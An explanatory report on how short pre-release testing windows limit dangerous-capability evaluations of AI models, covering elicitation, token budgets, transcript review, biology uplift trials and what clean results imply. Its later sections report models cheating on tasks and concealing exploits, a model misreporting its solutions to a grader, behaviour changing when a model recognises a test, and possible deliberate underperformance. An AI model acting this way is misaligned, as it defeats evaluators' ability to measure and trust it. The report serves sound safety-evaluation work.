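Running the same tasks on two models can reveal a jump in capability only if the new model performs near its best. In September 2024, METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview and spent four of them working on the scaffold. A few changes raised the model's scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when the access ended, so METR could not put a confident upper bound on the model's abilities. Spending those four days on more runs with the original scaffold would have produced more precise scores, but lower ones.

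A first score is usually a lower bound on capability. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating can do that task, but a model that fails doesn't necessarily lack the skill. It may have refused, had a broken tool or reached a limit that ended the attempt too early. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the model could do with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration.

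The gap matters because attackers can spend months after a release improving on the evaluator's set-up, while evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to build a scaffold for the model they are testing, as Charnock and colleagues note.

### What evaluators can improve, and how long it takes

METR hopes that an experienced small team could complete its full elicitation procedure within a month, about twice the hypothetical team's whole testing window. This table gives rough time estimates for each kind of work, assuming the tasks already run.

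| Source of improvement | Rough time needed | Can it run unattended? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing refusals and tool errors | A few hours to two days | No, someone has to read the failed runs |
| Better prompts | Half a day to two days | Partly, because a model can write and test variants |
| A suitable scaffold | Several days to several weeks | Only the comparison runs |
| Larger token budgets | Minutes to change, then longer runs | Yes |
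| Repeated attempts | Minutes to change, then more runs | Yes, if scoring is automatic |
| Fine-tuning | One to several weeks, mostly to prepare data | Only the training itself |

Refusals and tool errors are the best place to start, because the fixes are quick and can make a large difference. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) calls these failures "spurious", meaning that a small fix removes them and also works on almost any other task. Another example is a scaffold bug that cuts off the end of the instructions. "Real" failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Some failures fall in between. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but telling it to check less could hurt its performance on other tasks.

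Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator who finds a spurious failure in the final runs can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success, but real failures still count as failures. The team can stop once it has fixed the spurious failures and worked on the five most important causes of failure in a set of practice tasks, even if new kinds of failure keep appearing. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

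Unfixed errors reduce the number of useful runs. The hypothetical team planned 28 cyber runs just above the threshold, which gave it a 76% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 5% of the time. If a quarter of those runs end in refusals or tool errors, only 21 test the model's ability, and the chance falls to 66%.

Better prompts can also help, but a team that tunes its prompts on the tasks it reports may overstate what the model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators explore by hand with two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the items, and keep the other 20–30% for the final result. With 20 agentic tasks, that leaves only four to six for the final result, so a team with a small task set would do better to tune on tasks from an older suite.

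Improving the scaffold takes longer, and the gains vary a lot. In an early experiment, METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agentic tasks. With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then raised it to 38% by adding better tools and prompts, along with a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, but this gain was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. These results suggest that it is easier to lose performance through a poor scaffold than to gain much over a competent one.

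The same experiment shows why fine-tuning seldom fits into a short window. METR trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, which nobody could collect in a few days. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, and thought full access to the weights might give substantially better results. Even with full access, fine-tuning may not reveal all of a model's capabilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model trained to imitate human demonstrations may do worse than it would with a strategy no human would use.

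### How scores rise with tokens and attempts

Raising the token budget takes almost no staff time and can reveal much more capability in cyber evaluations. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes work with Irregular in which the institute gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

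AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens added the same amount, about 5.4 points, the model would score 17.5% at 10 million tokens and cross a 25% threshold at about 26 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would report that the model was below the threshold, even though an attacker could push it above the threshold just by raising the token limit. An average run at the 50-million limit cost AISI only about $10, so the price would not stop many attackers.

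A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

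In the same work, AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time, a stricter version of the time horizon. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI says the longest task in its narrow cyber suite takes 12 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a team that keeps its old budget may also underestimate how fast capabilities are improving.

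In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in areas beyond cyber: command-line tasks (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) and medicine (HealthBench). The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the scaffold summarised earlier work when the record grew too long. The table shows the average gains from raising the inference budget above the level typical of published tests and from allowing more than one submission. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

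| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
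| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because published tests already allow many millions of tokens. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%, so an evaluator starting from a low budget would still see a large gain.

Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as successful if any of its answers was right. That scoring is fair for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again, but less fair for a biological protocol, where an attacker may have no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2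 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it didn't.

Evaluators with a fixed amount of computing power also have to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. Splitting one budget between ten attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. It added only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Agentic tests for dangerous capabilities are more like FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro than like an exam.

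Suppose the hypothetical team's six-hour runs use 50 million tokens each. In the same machine time, the team could replace its forty runs with 200 runs of 10 million tokens each. If the dangerous tasks take the model more than 20 million tokens to solve, all 200 short runs will fail. The team should keep most of its runs long and use short ones to check the set-up.

### When more effort changes little

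GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a counter-example. It gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, and it did worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with METR's. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different work. A simple scaffold that summarised earlier steps also did worse than METR's, though METR could not run either alternative on exactly the same tasks as its own scaffold. METR's later *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) similarly found that neither product appeared to beat METR's default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

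These results are evidence that METR's scaffold was already good for its software tasks. They don't show that a team with a new scaffold, or one testing cyber or biology, can skip elicitation. METR had refined its scaffold over many models, and the scaffold still needed four days of changes for o1-preview.

Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the typical token budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in AISI's simulated networks among seven models released up to February 2026. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, levelled off on The Last Ones, one of those networks, after completing most of the steps.

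Tasks that are too easy can also limit measured capability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could reveal little more on that suite.

### Why real detection curves start flat

The detection curve that the invented team used to divide its days leaves out the time before a test works. A more realistic curve stays at zero for the first d days, where d is the set-up delay, and then follows

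s(t) = 1 − exp(−k(t − d))

The best split gave biology 4.5 of the ten days, or 4.6 after adding back the tenth of a day lost to rounding. With k at 0.20, 4.6 days give a detection probability of 0.60. If unplanned set-up takes two of those days, 2.6 remain and the probability falls to 0.41. On the same illustrative figures, the expected loss averted for biology drops from 6.0 units to 4.1.

If the team knows about the delay in advance and the other threats need no extra set-up, it should give biology more time. The best split is then 5.7 days for biology, including the two for set-up, and 4.3 for cyber. This averts 14.6 units of expected loss, compared with 13.2 if the team drops biology and divides the time between cyber and AI research. Dropping biology is better only if its set-up takes more than about 3.3 days. A delay does the most damage where a threat has a small share of the time.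 For example, a one-day delay would use up the entire 0.7 days that the original formula gave to AI research.

Real curves probably also rise in steps, because repairing one tool can make a whole group of tasks solvable. They may level off well below 1. If the scaffold can't handle a file type that the dangerous tasks need, the team can repeat those tasks for weeks without detecting anything.

### Narrowing the gap before and during the window

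A team can avoid much of the delay by eliciting on an earlier checkpoint. If it does the two days of biology set-up before the window opens, the detection probability returns to 0.60, provided the work carries over to the final model. But AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A prompt that prevents refusals in one checkpoint may have no effect on the next, so the team still needs a few hours to check that its set-up works on the final model.

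The developer can save outside evaluators more time by supplying its best scaffold and a helpful-only model, which is a version that does not refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues class access to a helpful-only model, and the ability to turn off safety filters, as black-box access, the least intrusive kind. They place the scaffold's design in their most extensive level of disclosure because it could reveal trade secrets. A developer may therefore agree to share the helpful-only model more readily than the scaffold.

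Neither of these guarantees the model's best performance. The Codex result shows that a developer's product scaffold can be worse for a test than the evaluator's own, so the team should try both on a few tasks. The team should also ask about internal versions specialised for a particular domain. One contributor to the discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies sometimes have such versions and don't seem to test them.

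The team should also plot its score against the effort it spent. For token budgets this requires no extra runs, because the team can note when each success came and work out what the score would have been at every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the limit by comparing it with the score at half the limit:

g = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

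The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 22% at 25 million tokens and 25% at 50 million, g is about 10, so the 25% score is a lower bound that more tokens would probably raise. The paper treats a g below 1 as weak remaining growth.

This measure is imprecise when there are few runs. With forty runs, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 2.5 points to the score and makes g about 8. The team should report the number of late successes as well as the slope, and should check how the failed runs ended. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that if a limit interrupted most of these runs, a slightly more efficient model could score much higher. A curve that stays at zero is even harder to interpret, because a long attack may produce no complete success until the budget is very large.

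Plotting score against staff effort is less exact, but a simple log is enough. After each day of elicitation, the team can rerun the same few practice tasks and record the scores along with that day's changes. If the last day's changes still raised the score, the team should report this.

### How large a safety margin should be

Evaluators can allow for the remaining gap by adding a safety margin to the measured score before comparing it with the threshold. They can estimate the margin by extending the curve of score against tokens. In AISI's example, each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 points, so a team that stopped at 10 million tokens would add 12.5 points to allow for an attacker with 50 million. This margin accounts only for larger token budgets, and the score may not keep rising at the same rate.

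METR's elicitation improvements raised its GPT-4 agents' score by 8 points, but the scores before and after each had an error of about 6 points. If those errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points, and a cautious team would use the upper end. METR said its estimate of the gain could be too high, because it had chosen tasks partly for being ones its agents could sometimes solve, or too low, because it had left many obvious techniques untried. Dangerous tasks may also have more room for improvement if they are further from what the developer trained the model to do.

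A more general method converts each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation has the same effect as five to twenty times more training compute. To turn this into a margin, an evaluator has to know how scores on the dangerous tasks rise with training compute. If, for illustration, scores rose by 4 points per doubling of compute, the margin would be between 9 and 17 points. Eli and Joel worked on this kind of forecast in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* and acknowledged that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

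Leaving out the margin assumes that nobody will ever get more from the model than the evaluator did in a few days, and the evidence from o1-preview and the cyber tests makes that the least plausible guess. Still, it is fair to object that a margin built this way is too arbitrary to decide a release, and METR itself calls estimates based on its GPT-4 results very approximate. An evaluator can make the conclusion depend less on any one guess by reporting the result under several margins. If a model scores 10% against a threshold of 40%, it stays below the threshold with any of the margins discussed earlier. If it scores 28%, an 8-point margin leaves it below and a 16-point margin puts it above, so the team should report that the test did not settle the question.

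Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that they believe their margin is sufficient. To check the margin, another team would ideally then try to beat the result, and evaluators would compare the model's later performance with the projection. After several models, the size of past errors would give evaluators a better basis for setting the next margin.

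If a broken tool causes every attempt to fail, the model scores zero whatever it can do, and adding a margin of 16 points to that score gives a meaningless number. The team needs to check its set-up on tasks of known difficulty before it adds any margin.

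## Long tasks, transcript review and human trials that do not fit into days

Even after a team has a working scaffold and has settled on its prompts, running long agentic tasks can use up the rest of the testing window. Suppose the team in the invented case has forty tasks, wants five attempts at each, and allows eight hours per attempt. That makes 200 attempts and up to 1,600 agent-hours.

| Attempts in parallel | Time for the batch | Time if a fault spoils the batch and the team repeats it |
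|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 hours (6.7 days) | 320 hours (13.3 days) |
| 20 | 80 hours (3.3 days) | 160 hours (6.7 days) |
| 50 | 32 hours | 64 hours |
| 200 | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 16 hours |

Once all 200 attempts are running in parallel, extra machines make no difference. An agent's next step depends on the result of its last one, so two machines can't finish an eight-hour attempt in four hours. With twenty machines, the invented team would need 80 hours for this batch, but it set aside only about 24 for its full cyber runs.

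### What more computers speed up

Money is probably not the main obstacle to running more attempts at once. AISI paid about $10 for an average 50-million-token cyber run, and at that price all 200 attempts would cost about $2,000. Getting enough access could be harder, because the developer would have to allow about 5.2 million tokens a minute for fifty agents that each use 50 million tokens in eight hours.

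Adding machines also does little to shorten the work around the runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because of set-up, restarts, repairs and checks. If the runs take one day out of ten, doubling the number of machines saves half a day, and adding more can save at most one day in total.

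A team can limit the time lost to a fault by choosing the order of its runs. With fifty machines, it can attempt every task once in the first eight hours, then review those transcripts during the next eight. If the team finds a fault, it has lost at most 16 hours instead of 32.

It can also cut the number of attempts per task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that a model always or never solves adds very little information. Suppose the forty tasks divide in the same way and the model solves the mixed ones half the time. The standard error of the average score is then 6.8 percentage points with five attempts per task, 7.2 with two and 7.9 with one. Two attempts per task need only 640 agent-hours, which ten machines can complete in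 64 hours.

This saving applies to an average score, but the team should keep the repeats on tasks just above the capability threshold, where one success in twenty attempts could matter.

### Longer tasks and scarcer human baselines

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the figure would reach 54 hours by March 2027 and 108 hours by the end of June. METR's older suite could not have measured horizons this long, because METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours.

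An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a task that takes a person 27 hours doesn't necessarily need a 27-hour run. But some runs are still very long. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours, which is more than half of a three-day window even if everything works the first time.

Longer tasks are also more expensive to calibrate. The contractors who time tasks for METR have about five years' experience on average, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If a team wants n successful attempts at a task of T hours, and a share s of people succeed, it has to pay for about

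nT / s

hours of work, assuming that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. With three successes per task and half of the attempts failing, forty two-hour tasks need 480 hours of work. Forty 27-hour tasks need 6,480 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. The cost doubles whenever the tasks double in length, and people probably fail or give up more often on the longer ones.

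Evaluators therefore have fewer long tasks and often have to estimate how long humans would take to do them, which makes the results much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the noise to the scarcity of very long tasks, guesswork about how long humans take on them, and a task suite that the best models had nearly saturated.

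*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows how much models' estimated time horizons depend on the human times. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour estimate could become anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although it could change more if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check. A team can therefore be fairly confident when it compares a new model with its predecessor on the same tasks, but it should be less confident that a model is below a fixed limit, such as the 20-hour bound METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

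The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone projecting a trend to long tasks would do better to leave out progress between 2 and 30 minutes.

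Some research abilities can't be tested with checkable answers, so people have to mark the work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these cover judgement, which a coding suite mostly misses, but they take time from experts who are also needed elsewhere in a short testing window.

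### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When an evaluation has few long tasks, the result can depend on how evaluators treat a small number of runs. In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven full-time working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

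METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. A hypothetical example shows how a few such runs can have a large effect. Suppose a model makes about 1,000 runs on a task suite, including six attempts at each of ten tasks that take humans more than 16 hours. Of these 60 long runs, 15 succeed without cheating, 20 involve cheating and 25 fail. The success rate on the long tasks is 25% if the evaluator counts the 20 cheating runs as failures, 38% if the evaluator discards them, and 58% if the evaluator counts them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so in the last case it lies beyond most of the tasks and the evaluator has to extrapolate.

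None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a shortcut as a failure gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs would be reasonable if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which made the 71-hour estimate highly uncertain.

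With no robust figure of its own, METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion seems reasonable, but a trend can't show that a particular model follows it, and a model that cheats on one organisation's tasks may also have cheated on another's benchmarks.

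Cheating can itself be evidence of a dangerous capability. The exploits that GPT-5.6 Sol hid in its submissions required some of the same skills as an attack on a real system. A cyber evaluation team should record such a run as a failure on the assigned task and examine it separately as a possible sign of hacking ability.

Better figures would have required more runs. Evaluators can close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. They can also change the instructions, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. In the invented example, repeating 60 eight-hour runs on twenty machines would take another 24 hours, plus the time to repair each task, and the model might then find a different loophole.

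### What a deadline does to transcript review

Evaluators can correct a score for cheating only if they know which runs involved it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores.

A team can rarely read every transcript in a short testing window. If a transcript of an eight-hour attempt takes half an hour to read, 200 of them take 100 hours, or more than four working days for three people. The invented team has two days for scoring and reading across all its threat models.

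Transcript review should start with the successes on tasks above the threshold, because a cheating run can raise the score only if it counts as a success. One person can read a dozen of these transcripts in six hours. Reviewers should then read a sample of failures on the same tasks, where a broken tool or a refusal may have hidden a real capability.

Language models can screen much of the rest. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But people still need time to check what an automated reviewer flags. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The grader seemed to have bugs at first, but a closer look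 showed that the model had misreported its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. A reviewer with an hour left before a deadline might well have kept the first impression and recorded the runs as honest.

Expert review can also lower a score when nobody has cheated. A study in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

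Reading transcripts comes after the runs and before the write-up, so earlier delays reduce the time for it. If the invented team loses a day repeating a batch, and the dates for the write-up and developer review don't move, its two days of scoring become one. The easiest way to make up for the lost day is to report the automatic scores unchecked, and readers can't tell from a score whether anyone looked at the runs behind it. Evaluators should therefore publish how many transcripts they read and how they chose them.

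### Trials with human participants

Even a carefully scored test of a model leaves out the person using it. In the biological threat model, the harm depends on whether someone with little training can carry out laboratory work with the model's help. A human uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble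 the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, and could make as many attempts as they liked. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
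| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, participants who kept to the schedule | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The group with AI models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

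The result is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. By a standard formula, raising that chance to 80% would take about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

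No evaluator could fit this trial into a testing window. The participants averaged 37 sessions each and spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total. Recruiting more people would make the result more precise but wouldn't shorten the eight weeks, because each person has to learn the techniques and wait for cells to grow. Cutting the trial to ten sessions wouldn't help much either. So few people finished in 39 sessions that almost nobody would finish in ten, and the comparison would have to rely on intermediate steps.

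A team with a short window can therefore use, at most, a trial on an older model, and the results soon become outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during this trial, and participants then got access to both. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. The Center for Global Development, a policy research group, notes that a randomised trial can take two years or more from planning to final results, by which time the AI model may no longer be available.

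Here there is specific evidence that the old result may not apply to newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice held the participants back, a better model might help them more. But the participants also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that part of the difficulty was hands-on skills that are hard to teach through text.

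A team with a few days for biology could build on this work by giving the new model the questions that participants asked the old ones and having specialists grade the answers. A large improvement over the old models' answers would be a reason not to rely on the 2025 result. Finding out how many novices would succeed with the better advice would still take another trial.

Another trial of the same size could be informative if the effect were large. In an essay published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the study, gives a rise of 15 percentage points in the completion rate as an example of a result that would clarify the implications for policy. With 76 people per group and a completion rate of 6.6% without AI, a trial would have roughly an 86% chance of detecting that rise. In GovAI's summary of the essay, *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Righetti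 argues for running such trials every six months, separately from release schedules, and says that a lack of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than cost.

Trials can be shorter when the work happens on a computer. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. A team that had recruited participants in advance might complete a similar trial within ten days. METR's trial was a pilot, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by the time METR published the results on 30 November. The trial also compared two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

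### Models that recognise a test

A low score may also mean that a model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so recognition alone doesn't show that a score is wrong. Anthropic's scoring of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts. But cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

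Measuring the effect takes a new experiment that runs the same task with and without a cue that it is a test. peralice did this on a small scale by telling the model, in one added sentence, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the cost of the runs limited it to one change in wording. Repeating the forty-task batch with a second wording would bring the total to 3,200 agent-hours, or 64 hours on fifty machines. Equal scores would still not rule out deliberate underperformance, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

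Visible misbehaviour can make this easier to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI caught it. If later models showed far fewer such faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators could not check this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

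## What a clean result from a short test is worth as evidence

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, one transcript is enough to prove that it can, and a colleague can read the transcript and repeat the run. A clean result, in which the team finds no capability above the threshold, is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the capability or the test may have missed it. The weight the result deserves depends on the detection probability, s, which is the chance that the test would have found the capability if the model had it.

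### The chance that remains

Before testing, the example team (whose figures are all illustrative) estimated a 10% chance that the model had crossed the biology threshold. Its 4.6 days of work give it a 60% chance of detecting a model that has. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have crossed the threshold, and the test would find 60 of them and miss 40. The other 900 would also come back clean, correctly. So 40 of the 940 clean results, or about 4%, would be wrong.

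In general, if p is the probability before testing, a clean result leaves a probability of

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The calculation is simpler in odds, because a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has crossed the threshold by 1 − s. For biology, the odds start at 100 to 900 and end at 40 to 900.

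The table finishes the ten-day case. The last column uses the plan that keeps two days for AI research.

| Threat model | Before testing | Detection probability | After a clean result | After a clean result, two days kept for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30% | 81% | 8% | 10% |
| Biological weapons | 10% | 60% | 4% | 5% |
| Automated AI research | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Persuasion | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

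Under the best split of testing days, a clean result barely lowers the probability that the model has a dangerous AI research capability, because 0.7 of a day of testing would seldom find anything. The probability for persuasion stays at 20% because nobody tested it. If unplanned set-up takes two of the biology days, the probability of detecting a dangerous biology capability drops to 41%, and a clean result leaves about a 6% probability that the model has one.

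A lot of risk can therefore remain even when a report lists no dangerous capabilities. If the four threats are independent, the clean result lowers the chance that this model has crossed at least one threshold only from 55% to 36%. For the three threats the team tested, the chance falls from 43% to about 20%.

Extra days of testing lower the remaining probability only slowly. To bring the probability of a dangerous biology capability down from 10% to 1%, the team would need a detection probability of 91%, which on the same curve takes 12 days of testing biology alone. This assumes that the set-up can reveal the capability. If there is a one-in-five chance that it can't, perhaps because the scaffold lacks a tool that the dangerous tasks need, the detection probability can't exceed 80% and the remaining probability can't fall below about 2%, however long the team tests.

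A positive result can also be wrong, since a model may cheat or a scoring script may have a bug. Suppose 2% of models without the biology capability would still test positive. A positive result would then mean a 77% chance that the capability is real. But the team can investigate a positive result by reading the transcript, closing any loophole and running the task again, which may take a few hours. It has no equivalent check for a clean result and can only run a better test.

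### What a run of failures rules out

The formula needs estimates of p and s. A team can make a more limited statement from its attempts alone. Suppose the model fails a task n times in a row. The highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the rate q at which this many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. That means (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, or

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

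| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 30 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 | 10% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 59% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |

The last column is a worst case, since the true rate may be far below the bound or zero. But an evaluator who sees 30 failures still can't rule out that an attacker with 30 attempts would probably succeed. To rule out success by a patient attacker, the evaluator needs many more attempts than the attacker is likely to make, which is rarely possible when each attempt takes hours.

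GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed five times in a row at each of METR's two long software projects. A model with a 50% success rate on a project would fail five times in a row only 3% of the time, so these results suggest that the model would fail such a project more often than not. They don't show that it can't do the project.

The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test, with the elicitation the team used. A better scaffold might give a different success rate, and the earlier failures would put no limit on it. If refusals or tool errors spoiled ten of the 30 attempts, the bound rises from 10% to 14%. If the 30 attempts are spread over 30 different tasks, the bound limits only the average success rate. If the model can always solve one task in twenty of that kind, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 21% of the time.

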